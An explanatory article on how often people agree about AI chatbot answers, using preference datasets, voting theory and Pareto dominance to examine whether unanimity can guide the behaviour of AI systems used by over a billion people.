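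Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of the disputes they classified in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Other causes were formatting, requests with more than one reasonable interpretation, and how a chatbot should word a refusal. They conclude that most disagreement reflects taste rather than error. But they inferred the causes from the answers, so a careless choice between a long answer and a short one would look like a disagreement about length.

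Agreement also depends on the task. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), people scored single answers on qualities such as helpfulness and sensitivity. *STABLEVAL* (2026) summarizes ConvAbuse, a dataset of chatbot conversations labeled for abuse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three of the researchers judged whether answers agreed with the user inappropriately.

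| Task | Who judged | Judges per item | Share with identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers (MultiPref) | 189 crowdworkers and experts | 4 | 21% |
| Scoring one answer from 1 to 5 | 1,095 participants | 3.1 on average | 15% |
| Labelling abuse (ConvAbuse) | 8 annotators | 3.3 on average | 78% |
| Spotting inappropriate agreement | 3 of the researchers | 3 | 91% |

The 15 per cent figure overstates disagreement, because one person's 4 and another's 5 count as different even if both people would rank two answers the same way. The high figures come from tasks that give people a definition to apply, and people agree more often when they do that than when they state their preferences.

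### Majorities and dissenters

Developers usually combine several people's labels by majority vote, which hides any disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare answers in place of people, it picked a winner on 73.1 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which the human judges largely agreed, and on 73.8 per cent of those on which they disagreed. The researchers also found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, favoured one answer about as decisively whether or not people had agreed.

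Two groups of judges can rank models the same way overall while disagreeing about individual pairs of answers. Jha ranked six language models by how often people preferred their answers, and got the same ranking from the experts' labels as from the crowdworkers'. But on pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Jha also estimates that with 20 models instead of six, changing the judges would almost certainly have changed the ranking.

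People can also accept an answer that isn't their favourite. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged several answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. But an answer can meet this majority standard even if the third person finds it unacceptable.

### People in different countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people from many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. It focuses on value-laden and controversial subjects, where people would be expected to disagree. But each person judged answers from their own conversations. Jha points out that no two people therefore rated the same item, so the dataset can't be used to calculate how often they would have been unanimous.

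Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose a favourite among four answers to each, so about 5,000 people judged each set of answers. One answer was a language model's default. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with two opposite answers and a balanced one between them. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice.

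Most of the requests tested people's preferences on one of two scales, from traditional to secular values or from security to self-expression. Within each of the five countries, people's average choices varied widely on both scales, so limiting a group to one country would not remove the disagreement.

People's average choices had one peak, near the balanced answers. This is some evidence for the broad single peak that the 64 per cent majority rule requires, but averaging each person's choices over many requests would push the averages towards the middle anyway.

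Meta also released another preference dataset from this project, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Panels of that size are rare, but the researchers instructed a model to write answers that reflect diverse values, so people should disagree about them more often than about a chatbot's normal answers.

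### Careless answers and narrow panels

Careless labelling makes agreement look rarer than it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this by asking ten people to repeat some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons.

Ignoring ties, this is what would happen if each choice departed from a fixed underlying preference one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ten people with the same underlying preference would then all make the same choice only 11 per cent of the time. The sample is small, and some people may really have changed their minds. Still, a group that asked each person only once would mistake some of this inconsistency for disagreement between people. The researchers found slight preferences less consistent than strong ones, and used only the strong ones to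 test their models.

Other practices make agreement look more common than it is. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations for each answer but kept only the three that agreed most, and it removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It reports that this raised Cohen's kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping the closest three of five can create consensus, because even if five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always match.

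Zhang, Wang and colleagues reanalyzed the full set of annotations and found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences between answers, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports values above 0.8 for every part of a newer dataset from the same series. The version of kappa in these studies counts near matches as partial agreement, so it can be high even when judges give different labels. It also measures agreement between pairs of people, so it doesn't show how often a larger panel would be unanimous.

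A narrow pool has a similar effect. The three judges in *From Preference Data to Personalization* wrote the paper together, and ConvAbuse had only eight annotators. Even within MultiPref, agreement between two judges from one pool did not reliably predict the other pool's judgement, since 23.6 per cent of labels conflicted.

The answers can also be too similar to reveal a conflict. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 21 language models to answer the requests from their survey. In English, the models' answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of the people. Four answers drawn from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for diverse answers raised this to 60 per cent. People who choose among four secular answers may agree about which is clearest and never discover that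 some wanted a religious one.

### From four judges to a million

Jha's figures are enough to fit a model in which the level of agreement varies from pair to pair. The two-ball urn used earlier needs a third ball here because MultiPref's judges could also rate two answers as about the same.

The model starts with three balls, one for each label, so the second judge gives the same label as the first with probability 2/4. If they agree, the third judge gives that label with probability 3/5, and if all three agree, the fourth does so with probability 4/6. The model therefore predicts that two judges agree on 50 per cent of pairs and four judges on 20 per cent. The measured figures are 49.9 and 21.1 per cent. The model also predicts that at least two of four judges have opposite preferences on 40 per cent of pairs, close to the 39 per cent that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found after leaving out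 the mildest conflicts.

The urn is equivalent to assuming that every possible split of the population among the three labels is equally common. The average probability that none of n people prefers the second answer is then 2/(n+2). That includes the cases in which everyone is indifferent, which have probability 2/((n+1)(n+2)). Subtracting these and doubling the result, to cover both directions, gives the share of pairs that dominance ranks:

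4n/((n+1)(n+2)).

The share is 53 per cent for four people, within the ceiling of 61 per cent. For large groups of n people, it is about 4/n, twice the share when nobody is indifferent.

The good fit does not make the projection reliable, because very different populations fit the same data. Suppose everybody prefers the same answer on 5 per cent of pairs, and splits on the other pairs are slightly more even than in the urn. Or suppose that 5 per cent of all labels are random, and the underlying splits are slightly more lopsided. (In both cases the splits follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model of random shares. Its parameter is 1.26 in the population with some consensus and 0.88 in the one with random labels. A value of 1 gives the urn.)

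| Population | Two judges match | Four judges match | Ranked by 10 people | By 100 | By 1,000 | By 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every split equally common | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 4 in a million |
| Everyone agrees on 5% of pairs | 49.9% | 20.9% | 30% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 5% of labels are random | 49.9% | 19.9% | 29% | 1.1% | 4 in 10 billion | effectively zero |

The three populations give almost the same results for groups of up to ten. For a million people, dominance could rank one pair in 20 or practically none, depending on how many pairs have almost no dissent. Four judges reveal very little about that, because they will still be unanimous about 96 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of people object to an answer.

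Projecting from a narrow panel can be even more misleading. Fitting the ordinary two-ball urn to the three researchers who were unanimous on 91 per cent of items requires a contagion parameter of about 7, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for most of the real elections discussed earlier. The fitted model implies that a million people would all agree on 36 per cent of the items. That is hard to believe, and the projection probably fails because three colleagues who share a definition are not a random sample of the million.

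MultiPref is a better basis, but its judges were paid, spoke English and judged pairs of answers to other people's requests. The projection for ten similar people is reasonable, and the one for a hundred is a rough guess. For a million, the data support only the weak conclusion that dominance probably ranks at most a small percentage of pairs.

### Rules for models

People might agree more easily on general rules than on particular answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organizes public input on AI, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote on existing rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. Anthropic's *Collective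 Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with the company's own rules in some areas and had different preferences in others.

Broad support for a rule is far from unanimity. A rule that 95 per cent of 1,000 people accept has 50 opponents.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

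The 80 per cent measures how often people agreed with a model, not with each other. Two people who each agree with it on 80 per cent of comparisons could disagree with each other on as many as 40 per cent. About 17 people judged each prompt. If they were a random sample, then given that average, all 17 could have sided with the model on anywhere from 2 per cent of comparisons (0.8^17, if every comparison was equally divisive) to 80 per cent (if all 17 agreed with each other every time). OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone.

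A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned the same participants' written criteria for a good answer into scores and tested them on new answers. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 per cent of comparisons, but an individual's choice on only a little over 60 per cent. Some of the criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues call some of these differences irreconcilable. They also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but note that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

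People agree more in surveys on AI policy in general. Anthropic's Public Record survey of Americans found broad consensus on most topics, with people differing mainly in how strongly they held a view. Differences in strength would not affect the Pareto test, but a broad consensus can still leave many thousands of dissenters in a country of that size.

On some questions there isn't even a clear majority. The Collective Intelligence Project has held seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in a round on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, nearly half of the respondents said AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps. If the rest would rather not have stricter rules, opinion is close to evenly split, and unanimity is least likely when the split is even.

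## What rare dominance means for consensus among millions of AI users

A chatbot has to respond to every request, even if only by declining to help. If dominance ranks at most a few per cent of pairs of answers for a million people, some other rule must settle nearly every choice about how the chatbot behaves. Real groups can be much larger, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Allowing for growth since then, 1.2 billion is a realistic number of people sharing one AI system.

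### Three rules for unranked options

When dominance doesn't rank the options, a group can keep the status quo until everybody agrees to leave it, allow any undominated option, or add another criterion. For the three flatmates, these rules lead to different homes. The last column of the table uses the highest total score as that criterion, which favours flat A with 24 points.

| Present flat | Keep it unless nobody objects to a move | Any undominated flat | Highest total score |
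|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | A, B or C | A |
| C | C | A, B or C | A |
| D | A | A, B or C | A |

The status quo rule never leaves anyone worse off than before, but its result depends on where the group starts. The second rule can leave people worse off. If the three live in D and Ben signs the next lease, he can choose his favourite, C, which is undominated, even though Ana and Carla both scored it lower than D. Economists call an undominated option "Pareto optimal", but moving to one can still harm most of the group.

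In a very large group nearly every option is undominated, so the status quo rule blocks almost every change and the second rule permits almost anything. A developer could truthfully say that its chatbot's behaviour is Pareto optimal and that no proposed change has everybody's consent, but both statements would also be true of a very different chatbot.

Adding a criterion produces a decision, but the decision depends on the criterion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. The voters disagree about every pair of options, so dominance ranks none of them. Three voting rules applied to the same rankings choose three different options. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, chooses C. Instant run-off voting, which eliminates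 the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities form a cycle, chooses B.

### Unanimity and what it costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would want before knowing which proposals would come up. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (available on Econlib), they plot the costs a person expects from other people's decisions against the number of people who must agree. These costs fall as that number rises, and reach zero when everyone must agree, because nobody will consent to a decision that harms them.

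If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity*. But agreement takes time and bargaining, and more of both as the number of people who must agree rises. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only these decision costs mattered. The best rule for a person has the lowest sum of decision costs and the costs that other people's decisions impose on them.

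Buchanan and Tullock drew general curves, but the uniform-p model used earlier makes it possible to put numbers on them. Suppose the number of people who object to a new proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, and the group accepts the first proposal with at most j objectors. A proposal passes with probability (j+1)/(n+1), so the group considers (n+1)/(j+1) proposals on average. The accepted one has j/2 objectors on average, so each person's chance of being among them is j/(2n). If considering a proposal costs each person c, and being overruled costs h, the total is

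c(n+1)/(j+1) + hj/(2n).

Unanimity (j = 0) is the least burdensome rule only if h, the harm of being overruled, is more than n(n+1) times c, the burden of considering a proposal. That threshold is 12 times c for three flatmates, 110 times for ten, and about 1.4 × 10^18 times for 1.2 billion people. If considering a proposal takes a minute, unanimity among 1.2 billion people would be the least burdensome rule only if being overruled were worse than spending about 2.7 trillion years reading proposals.

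For large groups, the best share of objectors to allow is √(2c/h), whatever the size of the group. The best threshold is 90 per cent if being overruled is as bad as losing 200 minutes, and 99 per cent if it is as bad as losing 20,000 minutes, or two weeks. This assumes that everybody is equally likely to be overruled. Members of a minority who expect to lose repeatedly would want a higher threshold, as would people who fear a severe loss.

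The argument for unanimity also leaves out the costs people impose by blocking a change. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) describes how, under any weaker rule, some people can impose costs on others who haven't consented. But if a chatbot declines to discuss contraception and one user in a billion wants it to stay that way, a unanimity rule keeps the refusal in place for everyone who needs the information. Buchanan and Tullock's external-cost curve, which is at zero under unanimity, doesn't include their loss.

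Buchanan and Tullock avoid some of this difficulty by asking for unanimity on the rules instead of on each decision. People who don't know which side of future disputes they will be on might all accept a rule requiring 90 per cent support. Such agreement is more plausible in a small group writing its constitution than among 1.2 billion people, some of whom already know that they hold unpopular views.

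### Proposals designed to win agreement

Most of the earlier calculations treat options as random, but people who need everybody's agreement design their proposals to get it. They compromise, combine issues into packages, and compensate those who would lose. Buchanan took this idea from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who in 1896 treated public spending as an exchange that could benefit everyone if the taxes for it were divided suitably. The low share of ranked pairs among random options therefore understates what negotiators can achieve.

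Careful drafting alone can't produce unanimity in a very large group. If only one user in a million objects to a proposal, it still has about 1,200 objectors among 1.2 billion users. For an even chance of no objectors, the objection rate would have to be about one in 1.7 billion.

Compensation is more promising, because it deals with the people who actually lose. Suppose a change to a chatbot is worth a dollar each to 99 per cent of 1.2 billion users, while the other 12 million would each need five dollars to accept it. Paying them costs $60 million, or about five cents for each person who gains. The change then dominates the status quo, which it wouldn't do without the payments.

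Finding out who the losers are is difficult. If users can get five dollars by claiming to dislike the change, many who like it will make the same claim. If everybody does, the bill is $6 billion, about five times what the change is worth to those who gain. Under a unanimity rule, a single user could also threaten to block the change unless they received a large part of the total gain. Anonymous chatbot users have less reason to avoid such tactics than governments in a council of 27, which know each other and will negotiate again.

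The design argument also doesn't apply to most AI answers, such as those in MultiPref, because nobody has negotiated them.

### Too incomplete to choose

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen objected to relying on Pareto dominance alone, both because it decides so little and because of what it allows. A society in which some people starve while others live in luxury is Pareto optimal if the only way to help the starving is to take something from the rich. Dominance gives no reason to reject such an arrangement, and a status quo rule would preserve it.

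The usual reply is that dominance is a filter, and another criterion has to choose among the options that pass. There is a good argument for this. A criterion that gives positive weight to everyone's interests will never choose a dominated option, because the option that dominates it scores higher. People who disagree about how to weigh those interests can therefore all accept the filter.

As shown earlier, though, about 29 of a thousand options remain undominated with three independent criteria, while 999 remain with twenty independent people. For a large population, the reply answers Sen's objection but makes dominance nearly irrelevant. The further criterion then determines nearly the whole choice, and Sen's question of what that criterion should be remains open.

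### Machines that serve several people

AI researchers have used Pareto optimality both as a goal for machines with several owners and as a minimum standard for training on human feedback. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple with a household robot, who might share a machine instead of each getting their own. They must agree on its policy, meaning what it will do in every situation it may face.

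Critch first shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' expected benefits. In engineering, a weighted sum could miss a compromise such as (4, 4) between designs scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10). Critch avoids this by letting the machine choose at random between policies. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party 5 on average, so (4, 4) is now dominated. Critch also counts a policy as optimal unless another is better for both parties, which is a looser test than the one used so far.

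Pareto optimality does not determine the weights, which set how much each party's interests count. The results extend to any number of parties, so a machine for 1.2 billion people would need 1.2 billion weights. Critch calls Pareto optimality "not an adequate solution concept on its own", since a machine that serves only one of its two owners satisfies it.

When the parties have different beliefs, fixed weights are not enough. In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from splitting it equally.

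The robot can find this policy by starting with equal weights and multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot then observes. When the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her everything then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while sharing scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. In general, a Pareto optimal machine must shift its priorities towards whoever predicts its observations better. The follow-up paper *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) notes that fixed weights are enough when everyone has the same beliefs.

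Alice and Bob reach this agreement only because they disagree about a fact. If the cake is actually equally likely to look red or green, each can expect only 15, and both would have done better to share. Counting all agreements as consensus therefore means counting some that would disappear if people knew more.

Dominance also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Critch treats this as a separate requirement, since a Pareto optimal policy can leave somebody worse off than having their own machine would. A chatbot's users presumably prefer it to having none, so nearly all of them would support it over that fallback, as they would many quite different chatbots. If the fallback is last month's version, hardly any new version would have unanimous support. Neither comparison includes people who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it.

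### Pareto optimality as a minimum standard

Developers usually turn people's comparisons into training signals with a reward model. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) propose in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that if every person prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher. All standard voting methods satisfy this condition in ordinary elections. Ge and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a reward model can violate it if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

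Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one person. To put numbers on it, suppose a rater judges answers on detail and courtesy and counts courtesy twice as much. Answer B scores 0 on both. Answer A scores 1 on detail and 0 on courtesy. Answer C scores −0.1 on detail and 0.1 on courtesy, so the rater slightly prefers it to B. The rater ranks the answers A, C, B.

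Training selects weights that put wide gaps between preferred and rejected answers, with the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The widest gaps are between A and the other two answers, and putting weight on detail widens them most. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.998 and courtesy about 0.06. Answer C then scores about −0.09, which puts it below B, although the only person consulted prefers C to B. With several raters, disagreement limits the weights without an explicit constraint, because widening the gap between two answers increases the penalty from everyone who prefers the lower-scoring one.

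Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can still violate Pareto optimality, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width above one. They also show that weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealized case where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. This suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing more carefully which answers people compare.

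Ge and colleagues repair the rule itself by considering only rankings that a weighted sum of features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Their method fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the available answer that wins the most majority contests against the others. Dominance thus acts as a filter, and majorities decide the rest, or everything if no pair is unanimous.

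The repair assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each person's own ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and let each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum, keeping the deviations as small as possible. When majorities form a cycle, they override some majority preferences but never a unanimous one. For example, in the earlier cycle among four flats, where the flatmates' rankings differed from those behind the table above, all three preferred A to D, while two-to-one majorities preferred D to B, B to C and C to A. Overriding the majority preference for B over C leaves the order C, A, D, B, which keeps A above D.

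A developer can't calculate such deviations for answers that nobody has rated, so Nasipuri and colleagues also fit weights that don't require the deviations. On a dataset of deliberations with separate labels from each person, these weights violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12 per cent less often than the usual method. The figure combines both kinds of preference, so it doesn't show how many of the violations concerned unanimous ones.

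The Pareto condition can matter even when unanimity is rare. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that it is worth studying because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes increasingly unlikely with many raters, so they treat principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. With three independent principles, dominance would rank a quarter of all pairs, so the condition constrains a reward model considerably. Almost any reward model would satisfy it with 1.2 billion voters, because they would have hardly any unanimous preferences to violate.

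The condition can also look stronger than it is when few people judge each pair. If only one person compares each pair of answers, every pair looks unanimous. A reward model that matches all these preferences reflects only the views of whoever rated each pair.

The rule already used to choose among undominated answers is often close to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard training method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does if the reward model is flexible enough and has complete data. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. Developers who first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict in effect rank answers by how many majority contests they win instead.

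### A panel of 1,000 with no objector

A developer can't ask 1.2 billion people about every change, but it can ask a random panel of 1,000. If a share q of all users object, the chance that the panel includes none of them is (1−q)^1000, which is about 5 per cent when q is 0.3 per cent. So if nobody on the panel objects, that result is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with objections from up to 0.3 per cent of users, or 3.6 million people. Among 900 million users, the figure is 2.7 million.

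| Random panel with no objector | Largest share of objectors (95% confidence) | Objectors among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 35 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,600 |

Ruling out even one objector with 95 per cent confidence would require asking 95 per cent of users, or 1.14 billion people. This is because a lone objector, equally likely to be any user, would have a 5 per cent chance of being among those not asked.

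Requiring a panel to be unanimous in effect sets a threshold for how many users can object to a change, though chance also affects the result. A panel of 1,000 has an even chance of approving a change that 0.07 per cent of users (about 830,000 people) object to. A panel of 12 has an even chance of approving one that 5.6 per cent (67 million people) object to. A smaller panel agrees more easily because it is less likely to include someone who objects.

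These calculations assume a random panel whose members say what the absent users would have said. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people who discuss a question for a weekend may come to agree for reasons that the others never hear. Deliberation may well improve the decision, but unanimity reached this way is even weaker evidence that nobody outside the panel objects.

### Ways round unanimity

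Four approaches could make collective decisions about AI systems feasible. Each gives up something that the Pareto test protects.

| Approach | Who can still block a change | Whose objections don't count, among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only the people affected | Every affected person | Everybody classed as unaffected |
| Personal settings | Nobody, because each user decides for themselves | People who object to others' settings |
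| Unanimous random panel of 1,000 | Every panel member | Up to 3.6 million objectors, at 95% confidence |
| 99 per cent threshold | Any group of more than 12 million | Up to 12 million objectors |

Asking only the people affected preserves unanimity if everybody else really is indifferent, and it works best for small groups. Ten people who each have a 1 per cent chance of objecting will usually be unanimous. If one user in a million is affected, that is 1,200 people, and the chance that none objects is about 6 in a million. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. Parents may care what a chatbot tells other people's children, and a religious community may care how it describes their faith to strangers. Excluding their objections may be right, but it requires a judgement about which preferences deserve a say, which the Pareto test does not provide.

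Personal settings go further by making many shared choices unnecessary. Twenty yes-or-no settings give about a million combinations. If the tastes of 1.2 billion people were independent, each combination would be the favourite of about 1,100 of them, so no combination would be dominated as a shared choice. If users choose for themselves, each answers twenty questions and gets their favourite. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that splits up to eat at different restaurants instead of forcing a minority to go somewhere they dislike.

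If people care only about their own settings, nobody has reason to object to what others choose. Sen showed in 1970 that this breaks down when they care about each other's. Suppose Ben keeps adult fiction switched off in his chatbot and Carla keeps it switched on in hers, but Ben cares most that Carla switch it off and Carla cares most that Ben switch it on. Both would prefer the settings reversed, so the result of their free choices is Pareto-dominated. Most people would still leave the settings alone and say that preferences about other people's private choices should count for less, which means setting aside the Pareto test in such cases.

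Some choices can't be left to each user. A chatbot's maker has to decide whether it will help anyone plan a crime, which settings to offer, and what the defaults are. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may conflict. Critch worries that countries that fail to agree on a shared system will race to build competing ones. Separate systems are still useful as a fallback, because people who can leave are harder to exploit in a negotiation.

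A model can also present several views in one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest showing the user a few responses that together represent what people want. This may satisfy more people than any single view would, but someone who finds one of the views offensive can still object to its inclusion.

Panels and thresholds both give up unanimity in the population, and a panel can be used to test whether a rule meets a threshold. If 950 members of a random panel of 1,000 accept a rule, between about 93 and 96 per cent of all users would probably accept it, which is enough to show that the rule passes a 90 per cent threshold. The panel doesn't have to grow with the number of users. Thresholds can produce cycles, as already described, and the people they overrule may lose a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues discuss several ways of choosing panel members, including random selection as for citizens'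 assemblies, elections that represent groups in proportion to their size, and letting people delegate their say to somebody they trust. These methods affect whose views the panel reflects, but none of them gives people outside the panel a veto.
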